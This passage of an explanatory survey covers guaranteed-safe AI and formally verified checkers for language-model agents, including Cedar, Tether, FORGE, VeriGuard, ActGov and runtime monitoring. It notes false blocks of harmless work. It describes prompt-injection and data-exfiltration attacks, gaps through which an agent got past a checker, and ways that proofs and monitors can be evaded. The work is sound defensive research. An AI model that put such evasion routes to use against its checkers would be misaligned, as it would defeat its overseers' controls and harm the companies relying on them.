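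The programme did not show that such a system could succeed either. The grant was meant to produce a controller with a proved risk limit that outperformed uncertified ones, and the second round of physical applications was meant to put such a system into service. Both were cancelled, so the programme has not answered two of the three sceptical claims in its original plan. On adoption, events have so far favoured the sceptics, who expected mainstream AI to spread through the economy without guarantees.

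The cybersecurity problems need much simpler world models, so a sceptic might also see the move as a retreat from the hardest part of the framework, though ARIA does not present it that way. For a project that translates code from one programming language to another, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a world model that contains only the permitted inputs and the abilities of an attacker. For a self-driving car, they list road users, weather, the car's other components and human preferences. Success in the cybersecurity projects would therefore be good evidence that AI can find proofs about real software, but weak evidence that anyone can model a city's traffic or a national grid well enough to guarantee safety.

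### What the new thesis keeps

Ammann keeps all three components of the framework. The tooling teams are still developing languages for world models, specifications and certificates. The specifications can still limit the harm an AI adds compared with doing nothing. For physical systems, she still describes a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and wants a certificate for the combination, as in the Simplex architecture.

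She also wants monitors that compare incoming data with the world model. On the small grid, a monitor would raise an alarm if wind power fell to 270 megawatts, even if there was no shortage yet, because the proof assumed at least 280.

The new thesis gives more attention to certificates that AI can learn. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of a system. The number keeps falling as the system runs, which shows that the system settles down. Suppose a controller halves the grid's deviation from its normal frequency every second. If *V* is the square of the deviation, *V* falls to a quarter of its value each second, so the frequency must approach normal. Anyone can confirm this without simulating the grid. People may be unable to write down a suitable *V* for a complicated neural controller, but an AI can train a second network to compute one. A verifier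 then has to check that *V* falls in every relevant state.

The biggest change is that the programme originally aimed to guarantee the behaviour of AI systems while they worked, but now aims mainly to guarantee the things they produce, such as programs, control systems and scientific models. A company with an unverified payments agent could use the new tools to prove that the code of the agent's checker is correct, but it would have to get the checker and its rules elsewhere.

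As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. Part of the tooling budget therefore goes to interfaces that highlight unusual cases and hidden assumptions. She acknowledges that the benefit of using AI for this work depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are, even though nobody has to trust their proofs blindly. The programme ends in late 2027, and she has left open whether ARIA will invite another round of applications before then.

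## How do verified checkers for language-model agents work?

A company can already get both a checker and rules for its payments agent. Amazon sells a checker as a cloud service, and several research groups have published their own. These checkers all hold an agent's action until a program has compared it with a rule set, a list of permissions and prohibitions that many papers call a policy. They differ in which facts the rules can use, who writes the rules, and how much of the checker anyone has proved correct.

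### Tool calls

*Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) defines an AI agent as models and tools running in a loop. On each pass, a program called an orchestrator sends the model the task and a record of what has happened. The model replies with text, which may contain a tool call. A tool call gives the name of a tool and its arguments, such as "transfer funds" with an account number and an amount. The orchestrator runs the tool, adds the result to the record and starts the next pass.

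AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, points out in the article *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that the model can affect the outside world only through the orchestrator, so the controls belong there.

The checker can be placed at several points along this path. Amazon puts it in a gateway, a separate service between the agent and its remote tools. FORGE, a research system, wraps the agent software's own functions for starting tools. Tether, the Google DeepMind system from the first section, works in the operating system, where it can observe the effects of a coding agent's commands. The checker's position determines which actions it covers. Amazon's rules, for instance, apply only to calls that go through the gateway.

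### A second model or a fixed rule set

A company could also use a second language model to judge each action, as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code does in its Auto Mode. The second model can consider an action's purpose, which is hard to do with fixed rules. But it is as hard to verify as the first model, so its verdicts come with no proof. When Sistla and colleagues tested Auto Mode, it sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run, and it missed attacks hidden inside scripts.

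A deterministic rule set always gives the same answer for the same facts, even when its rules are wrong. Some checkers only execute their rules, while others also come with a proof that the rules have a particular property for every possible request or sequence of actions.

### Amazon's rules for single requests

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the commercial service in March 2026. Customers write rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed, and attach them to the gateway without changing the agent's code. The gateway blocks every tool call unless a rule permits it, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any that permit it.

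Suppose one rule permits refunds below $500 and another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. The gateway allows a $300 refund after 30 days. It refuses the same refund after 100 days, and it refuses a $600 refund at any time. The order of the rules makes no difference.

The facts that a rule checks can come from different sources. In one AWS example, customers get a bulk discount if they have platinum status and order at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the number of items in its tool call. The rule can require that number to be at least 50, but it cannot establish that the customer ordered that many.

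Cedar has no loops and no memory, so a program called Cedar Analysis can turn each rule into a logical formula and check it against all possible requests at once. It detects several kinds of mistake:

- A rule requires a customer to have gold status and platinum status at the same time. No request can satisfy it, because the author wrote "and" instead of "or".
- A rule allows a discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order.
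- One rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, but another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. The first rule never has any effect.

The program can also compare two versions of a rule set. In AWS's example, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and a developer changes it to exclude them only in orders of more than 200 items. The new version allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old one refused, even though the extra condition looks stricter. Cedar Analysis reports that the new version is more permissive for discounts and equivalent for refunds.

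Customers can also describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. According to AWS's documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, automated reasoning then looks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. These checks can miss a mistranslation, such as a refund limit of $5,000 instead of $500, because the resulting rule is still logically sound.

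Cedar's own software is partly proved and partly tested. Sistla and colleagues describe the analysis as verified in Lean. They report that Cedar's developers use differential testing for the engine that makes the decisions, giving the same inputs to the formal version and to the faster program that runs in practice, and comparing the results.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

A rule about a single request can miss harm that builds up over several steps. Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that has access to a sensitive file, the company's inventory. The agent may read the inventory and may upload a harmless status report to an outside website, but the inventory must not leave the company. The agent proposes three commands:

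1. Upload the report.
2. Copy the inventory over the report.
3. Upload the report.

The first and third commands are identical, so a rule that checks only the current command must allow both or refuse both, even though the third would send out the inventory.

Amazon has extended its service to cover some cases like this. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports the release of Dogwood, a language whose rules can refer to what the agent did earlier. According to AWS, every Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, so customers can keep their existing rules. In an example from the AWS documentation, an agent can transfer money only to an account it has looked up within the past hour. For the payments agent, such a rule would block a transfer to an account number that appeared only in a forged invoice, unless the agent could look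 up that account too.

Dogwood can also refuse the third command in the upload example if the agent copies files with a dedicated tool that names the source and the destination. The rule refuses to upload a file that the agent copied from the inventory within the past 24 hours. But if the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the rule doesn't match. The company needs a second rule for two copies, a third for three, and so on. With *m* kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns. For three kinds of action and chains of up to four copies, that is 120 patterns, and the agent can still upload the inventory after a chain of five copies.

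The company could instead forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory. This rule would stop chains of every length, but it would also block harmless reports written later. Sistla and colleagues make this comparison to show the advantage of their system, which records what each file contains instead of searching a log of past events.

### How Tether tracks sensitive data

Tether attaches a label to every file and network address. The levels of confidentiality are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, in ascending order. A second scale separates trusted data from untrusted data. The agent's context, meaning everything the model has read so far, also has a label. As the first section explained, Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and makes the changes permanent only if the rules allow. It reaches that decision in three steps:

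1. It traces the system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open, read or write a file or to connect to a network. A local proxy holds any outgoing network request.
2. It translates the system calls into abstract actions. There are eleven of these, including "read", "copy", "delete" and "upload".
3. It checks each abstract action against the rules and the current labels. A single refusal is enough for it to discard the changes.

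The proxy has to decide about a network request while the command is still running. It forwards the request if the rules have allowed everything up to that point. Tether can't recall a request that has already gone out, even if it discards the command's later changes to files.

The labels change according to fixed rules. A copied file takes the label of its source. A file made from several others takes the highest of their labels. If the agent displays a file, the agent's context rises to that file's level, and anything the agent then writes from its context gets at least that level. In the upload example, a simplified rule allows only Public files to leave the machine:

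| Command | Report's label beforehand | Decision | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allowed | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allowed | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Refused | Sensitive |

If the agent copies the sensitive data through a temporary file, that file becomes Sensitive and then so does the report, so the same rule refuses the upload after any number of copies. A different report copied from a public template remains Public, and the agent can upload it. If the agent overwrote the first report with the public template, the report's label would return to Public, because the label changes with the contents.

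System calls don't show exactly how data moves inside a program, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a copy, even if the script wrote something unrelated. This avoids missing real transfers but sometimes makes a harmless file look sensitive.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Tether defines its rule language inside Lean 4, so the checker runs the same definitions that the proofs are about. Some of the proofs hold for every rule set in the language. For example, adding a permissive rule can never cancel another rule's refusal, and a refused action leaves all the labels unchanged.

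Other proofs establish seven properties of the 24 rules that the researchers used in their experiments. These properties hold for any starting state and any sequence of allowed actions, however long. For example, Secret data never enters the agent's context if the agent starts without any, and Secret data never leaves the local network.

Part of the proof shows that if the agent's context starts at the level Sensitive or below, its label never reaches Secret, whatever the agent does. Only two of the eleven abstract actions, reading something on the machine and receiving data from the network, can raise the label. The rules block both when the source is Secret. If they allow the action, the source is at most Sensitive, so the context's new label, which is the higher of its old label and the source's, is also at most Sensitive. The other nine actions leave the label unchanged. The full proof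 also shows that the data itself cannot reach the context by a route the labels don't reflect.

The researchers used a language model to search for these proofs, which Lean's kernel then checked. When a proof fails, the model can look for a counterexample, which is a sequence of allowed actions that breaks the property. The developer can use the counterexample to repair the rules.

All these results concern abstract actions. If the tracing component missed a copy, the report would keep its Public label and the inventory could leave the company, even though every proof was correct. The researchers could only test this component. They generated random sequences of file operations, carried out each operation with a randomly chosen command or system call, and compared the resulting labels and decisions with the correct ones.

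The researchers also told an agent running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to get past the checker, either by sending out a protected file or by changing one it was not allowed to change. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time against the first version. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. After they fixed the gaps, no attack on the third version succeeded.

### How well Tether blocked attacks

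Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs by coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Some agents had only an ordinary task, and others also had a harmful one, such as stealing data. The researchers put the same runs through Auto Mode, once with its default settings and once with Tether's rules added to its instructions.

| Checker | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | False blocks | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | False blocks |
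|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's rules | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether was clearly better on the first benchmark. On the second, the language model with Tether's rules missed two attacks but stopped only a third as many harmless runs as Tether did.

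Of Tether's 74 false blocks, 50 came from changes to protected files that the task had not called for, and 7 from contact with websites the task had not declared. Sistla and colleagues consider these refusals correct under the rules. The other 17 came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk. Such a search opens secret files along with all the others, so Tether has to treat the secret files as read by the agent.

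The results may be better than a new user should expect. The researchers refined the rules by trying them on benchmark runs, and they adjusted the labels and the list of permitted websites for each task. The runs were also recordings, so the agents couldn't react to a refusal by finding another way to attack or to finish the job.

The perfect score also covers only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. The paper gives percentages for the excluded runs but no counts, and it doesn't make clear which totals the percentages refer to. It puts the share of runs that require a judgement about content at 28.2% for MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% for LinuxArena. For example, an agent might write malicious code into a file it has permission to edit, and no rule about the movement of data would stop it.

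A further 36.3% and 71.5% involve background processes or databases. Tether cannot follow data through these, but it can detect them and either block them or ask the user. The researchers did not count such runs as successes or failures in the main results.

### FORGE and chains of events across several agents

Tether follows data through one computer, but companies also connect several agents, and a dangerous request may pass through two or three of them before it is carried out. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which keeps a graph of events for the whole system. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, and an arrow from one event to another means the first may have influenced the second.

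Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside supplier, and the document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to a stranger. Security researchers call this attack a prompt injection. The agent reads the document, then an internal file, and then tries to send an email to an outside address. Each step could be harmless by itself. FORGE follows the arrows back from the email, finds both the untrusted document and the sensitive file, and blocks the email under this rule:

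Deny(*a*) if ExternalSend(*a*) and Tainted(*a*) and HasSecret(*a*).

Two more rules define "tainted". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or if it depends on a tainted event. Because the second rule is recursive, the two rules cover chains of events of any length, including those that run through several agents. The definition of "has secret" works the same way. The rules are written in Datalog, a language from database research in which every evaluation finishes and gives a single answer.

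The graph also distinguishes influence from timing. If two agents are running at the same time and one reads an untrusted document just before the other sends an email, the graph connects the two events only if a message or result passed between the agents. Within a single agent, FORGE makes the more cautious assumption that each reply depends on everything in the conversation that the model received. Once an agent has read both an untrusted document and a secret, the rule above therefore blocks all its external emails, even ones that use neither.

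Rules can also require an agent to complete certain steps before it takes an action. In a version for Microsoft's coding assistant Copilot Chat, an agent cannot publish its code until security scans have covered every recent change.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the email case with GPT-4.1-mini. When the agent had only a prompt telling it not to leak data, it sent secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them under any of three sets of rules, and it still delivered the harmless email in a separate task every time.

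One test of FORGE used MALADE, a system of several agents that looks for side effects of drugs. An agent had to get a supervisor's approval before querying the US drug regulator's database, and approval from an earlier session didn't count. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. They reached the right answer in every trial either way.

On AgentDojo, a larger benchmark for prompt injection, attacks on an agent running GPT-4o succeeded 14.1% of the time when its only defence was a repeated reminder of the user's request. Palumbo and colleagues added two rule sets and tested each separately. The first refuses important actions once the agent has read untrusted content, and reduced the attack success rate to 0.6%. The second checks whether the user asked for the action and where its arguments came from. It reduced the rate to 0.9% and let the agent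 finish nearly twice as many ordinary tasks as with the first, though fewer than without FORGE.

AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even though FORGE blocked them. Excluding these, the attack success rates were 0.3% and 0.2%. The remaining attacks worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test.

Palumbo and colleagues claim a formal guarantee that no forbidden action runs, but they support it with an argument about the design, not a machine-checked proof. The argument assumes that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and that the graph contains every relevant event and connection. Code that opens a network connection without using one of the software libraries that FORGE wraps violates the first assumption. Palumbo and colleagues also present no proof that a rule set has properties like Tether's seven.

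### VeriGuard and rules written by a model

Writing rules by hand takes time and skill. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) gives most of this work to a language model. The user describes a requirement in English, and the model writes a Python function that returns "allow" or "deny" and a set of formal conditions that the function must meet. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous and runs the function on automatically generated tests. The program Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets the conditions for every input. If the proof fails, the system sends the error message back to the model, which revises its work.

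The statement that Nagini proves has the form

{*P*} function {*Q*},

which means that if *P* is true before the function runs, *Q* is true afterwards. Suppose the accounts department wants the payments agent never to pay a new supplier more than £1,000. The function takes two inputs, the amount and whether the supplier is new. *P* might require the amount to be positive. *Q* might state that if the function returns "allow" for a new supplier, the amount is at most £1,000.

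When the agent proposes a payment, VeriGuard has to supply these two inputs. It uses a language model for this too, because the information may be scattered through the agent's text and Miculicich and colleagues consider fixed code too inflexible. If a forged invoice mentions ten years of cooperation, the model might record the supplier as an old one. The function would then allow a payment of £50,000, and its proof would still hold.

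The conditions can also be wrong, because a language model wrote them. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check whether the conditions express what the user meant.

VeriGuard was tested on Agent Security Bench, whose attacks include prompt injections, false entries in an agent's memory and hidden triggers in its planning. The agents ran on four models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The average attack success rate was between 49.9% and 63.7% without a defence, depending on the model, and zero for all four models with VeriGuard.

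But a simpler defence, in which a language model received the same information and judged each action directly, also reduced the rate to zero, although agents using VeriGuard finished more of their legitimate tasks. When the researchers added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, the rate reached zero before they added formal verification. These experiments therefore support using explicit code to decide what to block, but they don't show that proving the code correct stopped any attacks.

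A second pair of benchmarks tested whether VeriGuard refused requests that a user had no right to make. It made no errors on questions about hospital databases. On web tasks, it caught 99% to 100% of the forbidden actions, but 5% to 9% of its refusals were mistakes.

Miculicich and colleagues also tried different responses to a violation. When VeriGuard only warned the agent and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded, because the agent could still carry out the unsafe action. When VeriGuard also stopped the tool call, the success rate fell back to zero.

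### ActGov and a finite set of records

VeriGuard's model can fill in any value that the function accepts. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) restricts the choice. It describes every proposed action with a fixed set of records, each with only a few possible values. The records include whether the task needs this tool, whether the action sends data outside, and where an argument came from. Ordinary code fills in some of them, and a language model chooses from a list to fill in those that require understanding text. The system combines these values to produce the rest.

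If the number of records and values is finite, a program can examine every combination. ActGov uses Z3, a solver that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula. Before the rules go into use, Z3 searches for a combination that the rules allow but that breaks a safety requirement.

Suppose a system records three yes-or-no facts about each message: whether it goes outside the company, whether its address came from untrusted content, and whether the user approved it. A draft rule allows the message if it stays inside the company or the user approved it. The safety requirement is that no message goes outside to an address from untrusted content. Z3 finds that the draft rule breaks this requirement in one of the eight possible combinations, when the user has approved an outside message to an address from untrusted content. The developer can fix this by counting approval only if the address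 did not come from untrusted content. No combination then breaks the requirement, and the rule can go into use.

A language model writes ActGov's draft rules as well. In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revised them over ten rounds with human reviewers, using half of the attack cases in each of two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the more varied AgentDyn. The researchers kept the other half for the test.

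On AgentDojo, ActGov reduced the success rate of attacks on four models from between 3.1% and 6.9% to zero. On AgentDyn, the rate fell from between 3.6% and 11.1% (10 to 31 of 280 attacks) to 0.7% or less (one or two attacks). The undefended agents already resisted most of these attacks, so the test was easier than Agent Security Bench.

The AgentDojo rules did not transfer well to AgentDyn. No attack succeeded, but an agent that completed 77% of ordinary tasks without a checker completed only 10% with the rules.

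Z3's result covers every combination of records, but not the step in which the model produces them. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model has less room for error when it chooses from a short list than when it makes the whole security decision. That is plausible, but the model still reads text that an attacker may have written. If it records an attacker's address as one that came from the user, Z3's result applies to a combination that doesn't match the address's real source.

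### Proofs, tests and trust

The table sets out what each system's developers have proved, what they have only tested, and what a user has to trust.

| System | Proved | Only tested | Trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service with Cedar | Absence of certain logical errors, for all single requests | Match between the running engine and its formal version | The gateway, the login tokens, and the model's arguments where rules use them |
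| Tether | General properties of the rule language, and seven properties of one rule set over sequences of any length | Translation of system calls into abstract actions | The operating system, the tracing tools, Lean and the initial labels |
| FORGE | Nothing by machine; a design argument under two assumptions | Blocking of attacks and unauthorised actions | The interception of actions, the event graph and the Datalog engine |
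| VeriGuard | That the rule code meets its formal conditions | Blocking of attacks, including the model's reading of inputs | Nagini, the conditions and the model that fills in the inputs |
| ActGov | That the rules meet the safety requirements for every combination of records | Blocking of attacks, including the model's choice of records | Z3, the safety requirements and the model that fills in some records |

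For the payments agent, the choice depends largely on where the facts come from. A payment request already contains an amount and an account number, so a gateway can compare them with the company's own supplier records without a language model having to interpret anything. But unless a trusted system records each delivery, a rule such as "pay only for work the company has received" requires a person or program to read the correspondence and decide whether the work arrived, and a proof about the rule doesn't cover that decision.

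## What can a proved check still miss?

A misjudged delivery is only one of the ways in which a bad payment can get past a proved check. Suppose a company has a proof that its checker never approves a payment above £5,000, or any payment to an account missing from the supplier list. The company could still lose money in four ways:

- The specification omits a harm. The agent pays the same invoice twice, and the rules don't mention duplicates.
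- The world model is wrong. The designers chose the £5,000 limit because they assumed that the company could recall a payment until midnight, but the bank now settles payments in seconds.
- The checker's record of events is incomplete or false. A manager struck a supplier off by telephone, and nobody updated the list.
- The trusted base fails. A fault in the server sends payments to the bank without showing them to the checker.

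The proof is correct in all four cases.

### Harms the specification omits

People make mistakes even in very short specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an audit that found defects in 80 benchmark specifications written in Lean. These specifications are supposed to define exactly what a program has to do, but one accepted a program that always returned −1. Another was meant to make a program preserve the consonants in a text, but it accepted an empty output.

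Several of these defects came from missing brackets. A company might want to allow a payment if a manager has approved it and it is either urgent or small, which is

approved ∧ (urgent ∨ small).

Without the brackets, Lean parses the rule as (approved ∧ urgent) ∨ small, which allows every small payment, approved or not. A program that enforced the faulty rule would pass verification.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote checkers and proved them correct. Once machines had checked the code and the proofs, the result depended mainly on the specifications, which the agents had also written. Human and independent reviewers found defects in those specifications, and some in published standards too.

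One objection is that nobody can write a complete definition of safety. Nora Ammann, now director of ARIA's programme, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that most approaches to AI safety have this problem, but people with different interests can at least read and audit an explicit specification. When a developer instead trains a model on a list of written principles, it is unclear how they affect its behaviour. Ammann also suggests using AI to look for surprising consequences of a draft specification.

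The two reviews support her argument, since the reviewers found the defects by examining written specifications. It also holds for agents with open-ended tools, because a company can read its agent's rule set whatever the agent can do. But a missing rule is harder to find than a misplaced bracket. To notice that the payment rules ignore duplicates, a reviewer has to think of duplicates. An agent with a web browser and a command line can cause harm in many more ways than one that can only submit payments.

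Ammann's other answer is to specify only that a backup controller can still recover, as in black-box Simplex. For an agent with open-ended tools, this works for effects that the company can undo but not for disclosures. A list of reversible tools is not enough to separate the two, because a single tool can have both kinds of effect. With a command line, for example, the agent can write a script that edits a file, contacts a website or does both. The company therefore has to classify effects rather than tools, and decide what counts as recovery from each. A refund returns a customer's money, for example, but not the holiday the customer missed because of the wrong charge.

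Ammann concedes that the framework does not suit chatbots. A sceptical commenter on her essay sees a contradiction in how people promote the framework, because they cite closed, well-understood fields to argue that it is feasible but the dangers of general-purpose AI to argue that it is needed.

Ammann had partly answered this in the essay. She hopes that many narrow applications will together cover a wide range of uses, and expects some of them, such as verified software for power grids and water supplies, to limit the damage that a hostile AI or person could do elsewhere. This is a reasonable case for narrow applications, but it does little for a company whose agent already works in natural language. Formal rules can check the payments agent's account numbers and amounts, but its emails to suppliers raise the same problem as a chatbot's replies.

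### When the world model is wrong

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs can only be about a simplified and uncertain model of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the code would not make the onboard software fail, but no guarantee that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software. Dickson also objected that a proof about the physical world would need detailed data on its starting conditions, and that any guarantee would cover short periods at best.

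A world model can be wrong even when it describes a machine that people designed. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) presents a proof about xv6, a small operating-system kernel that students use, running on a RISC-V processor. The proof relies on a mathematical model of the hardware, which takes the place of a world model. The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the published model of the processor. A proof that relied on the faulty part of that model would have been about a processor that differs from the real one.

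Ammann agrees that a model never matches the world perfectly, but replies that it can be sound without being exact. Let *R* be the set of things that can really happen, *M* the set that the model allows, and *S* the set that the specification accepts. The model is sound if *M* includes all of *R*. If the verifier then proves that *S* includes all of *M*, *S* also includes all of *R*, even if *M* contains many things that can't happen. In her example, the model only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature. That is enough to show that equipment rated safe up to 60 degrees will be safe, without the exact temperature or complete data about the starting conditions.

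A sound model can still be too broad to be useful. If equipment is safe only up to 45 degrees and the model allows higher temperatures, the proof fails, even if the real temperature never exceeds 40. The sceptical commenter considers it laughable to claim that people can build sound models of complex situations that are precise enough to prove anything useful.

The electricity grid example in the ARIA section suggests that this objection is too sweeping, since ranges for demand and wind were enough to approve one command and refuse another. The objection is much stronger for an agent that writes to people. A sound model of an email to a supplier has to include everything the reader might do, such as forwarding the company's bank details to a fraudster. That outcome is unacceptable, so the proof fails for every email that contains the details. The designers could leave such reactions out of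 the model, but then it might no longer be sound.

Ammann herself considers the framework less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do, unless the differences between them average out. For example, a grid operator can predict the demand of a million households within a fairly narrow range, but a company can't predict one supplier's reply that closely.

### Monitoring the model

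Ammann also suggests a monitor that checks incoming data against the world model. She mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. It was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error. A monitor could detect when the ball left its predicted path and switch to a backup controller.

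Monitoring is useful even with a real guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model it relies on is right, and the monitor tests whether it is. The commenter approves of monitoring, but their argument that a real guarantee would make it pointless is therefore weak.

Some errors don't show until they have caused damage, which is a better reason for caution. For example, if the small grid's gas units shared a pipeline, the readings could look normal until every unit stopped at once.

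Monitoring means comparing events with predictions, which is even harder for an agent with open-ended tools. If an agent browses the web, almost any page may come back, so a sound model has to allow almost anything and very little would count as a deviation. A company could monitor narrower facts, such as how many payments the agent makes in an hour or which files it opens. Unusual activity would show that something had changed, but perhaps only after the agent had sent out a confidential file.

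### Has the framework only moved the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four things, each of which can differ from the next: the properties people want to always hold, the specification of what a system does, the implementation that does it, and reality. A framework with a world model, a specification and a verifier therefore does not solve the problem, because its supporters still have to show that the model matches the world and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly which threats matter and what would prevent them.

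The talk applies this argument to machines that make DNA. An earlier paper had proposed requiring such machines to prove each sequence safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote that paper and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the proposal was more modest. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper would stop the machine from making any others. Proving that the machine makes only the listed sequences is ordinary software verification.

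This moves the problem to the board, which still has to decide which sequences are safe, and a proof about the machine can't correct a mistake on the board's list. But the move is useful because the biologists can take months over a decision that the machine would otherwise have to make in seconds, and other people can review it. The HACMS geofence had the same advantage, since a line on a map is easier to check than an autopilot.

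Ammann argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit. Whether that helps depends on what the assumptions are about. A clerk can check the payments agent's assumption that "every account on this list belongs to a supplier", but nobody can check the equally explicit assumption that "no reader of this email will misuse it".

Dickson also predicted that AI would help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications, which he considered harder. The xv6 project is consistent with this. Its researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to help write the proofs and intermediate specifications, but they set out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in designing the specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

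### Missing and false records

Even a good rule is of little use if the checker has no record of what has happened. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents' records contain enough information to check rules about past events. They replayed recorded runs from existing benchmarks through MonPoly, a program that checks a log of events against rules written in temporal logic.

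They wrote five general rules. Each one requires an earlier approval for a risky type of action: destroying something, disabling a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. With G for "always" and O for "at some earlier time", the rule for destructive actions is

G(destructive(*a*) → O approved(*a*)), for every *a*.

Before the replay, a program turned each run into a list of events by looking for words such as "delete", "transfer" or "confirm" in tool names. In one run, the agent searched a database, read an entry, called a tool for confirming deletions and then deleted the entry. The program ignored the first two steps and recorded the others as an approval and a destructive action, so MonPoly raised no alarm. In another run, the agent sent data out with no approval on record, and MonPoly flagged it.

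The main test used runs of GPT-4o, without any defence, from the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo. The rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks, or 70.1%, but also 36 of the 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%. The results varied widely between the benchmark's four areas:

| Area | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack, a workplace chat service | 63.9% | 15.4% |
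| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| All four | 70.1% | 29.3% |

The AgentDojo runs contained no approvals, so the condition "at some earlier time approved" was never true and the rules flagged every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple keyword list would have given the same results. In banking, honest tasks also involve moving money, so the rules flagged most of them. The researchers consider the general rules suitable for choosing runs for a person to review, but not for blocking actions.

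The rules could at least have given a useful warning in many cases. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, MonPoly raised an alarm before the last harmful step, typically one tool call earlier. In another 17.7%, the first alarm came at that step, which would still be in time for a gatekeeper that checks each action before allowing it. The study used recordings, so it can't show how the agents would have responded to a refusal.

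A second benchmark, STAC, consists of 483 attacks in which a series of steps that look harmless leads up to a harmful one. The rules flagged the last step in 347 of them, or 71.8%. The researchers repeated the test with three other monitors, including VeriMon, whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and each flagged 347. The proof did not help VeriMon catch more attacks because VeriMon applied the same rules to the same list of events.

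### Why the approvals were missing

In each AgentDojo run, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. Better data extraction therefore wouldn't have found any approvals. STAC includes later user messages, but the user clearly gave permission before the harmful step in only 3 of its 483 attacks.

For comparison, the researchers examined τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers and have to ask before they change anything. In 52.5% of its 1,980 runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change. Approvals can therefore be recorded if the agent has to stop and ask. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch with such records.

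The researchers used three attack benchmarks, none of which gives the times of events, so they had to write their own logs to demonstrate rules about time. One rule allowed an agent to send data out only if the user had consented within the past 24 hours. MonPoly accepted a transfer 12 hours after consent and flagged the same transfer after 48 hours. This shows that the language can express such rules, but not that they would catch real attacks.

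A company that runs its own agent can do better than the benchmarks because it controls what the agent has to ask and what the system records. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event, including the time, the object and recipient of the action, the source of the information, the approval the action relies on, and the state before and after.

### Using the history of payments

Where the recordings contained useful history, more precise rules worked better. In one pair of banking runs, the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the honest run, the money goes to a supplier whose account appears in the past transactions, while in the other it goes to an account that appears only in an email. A rule that checks only the final call can't distinguish the two runs.

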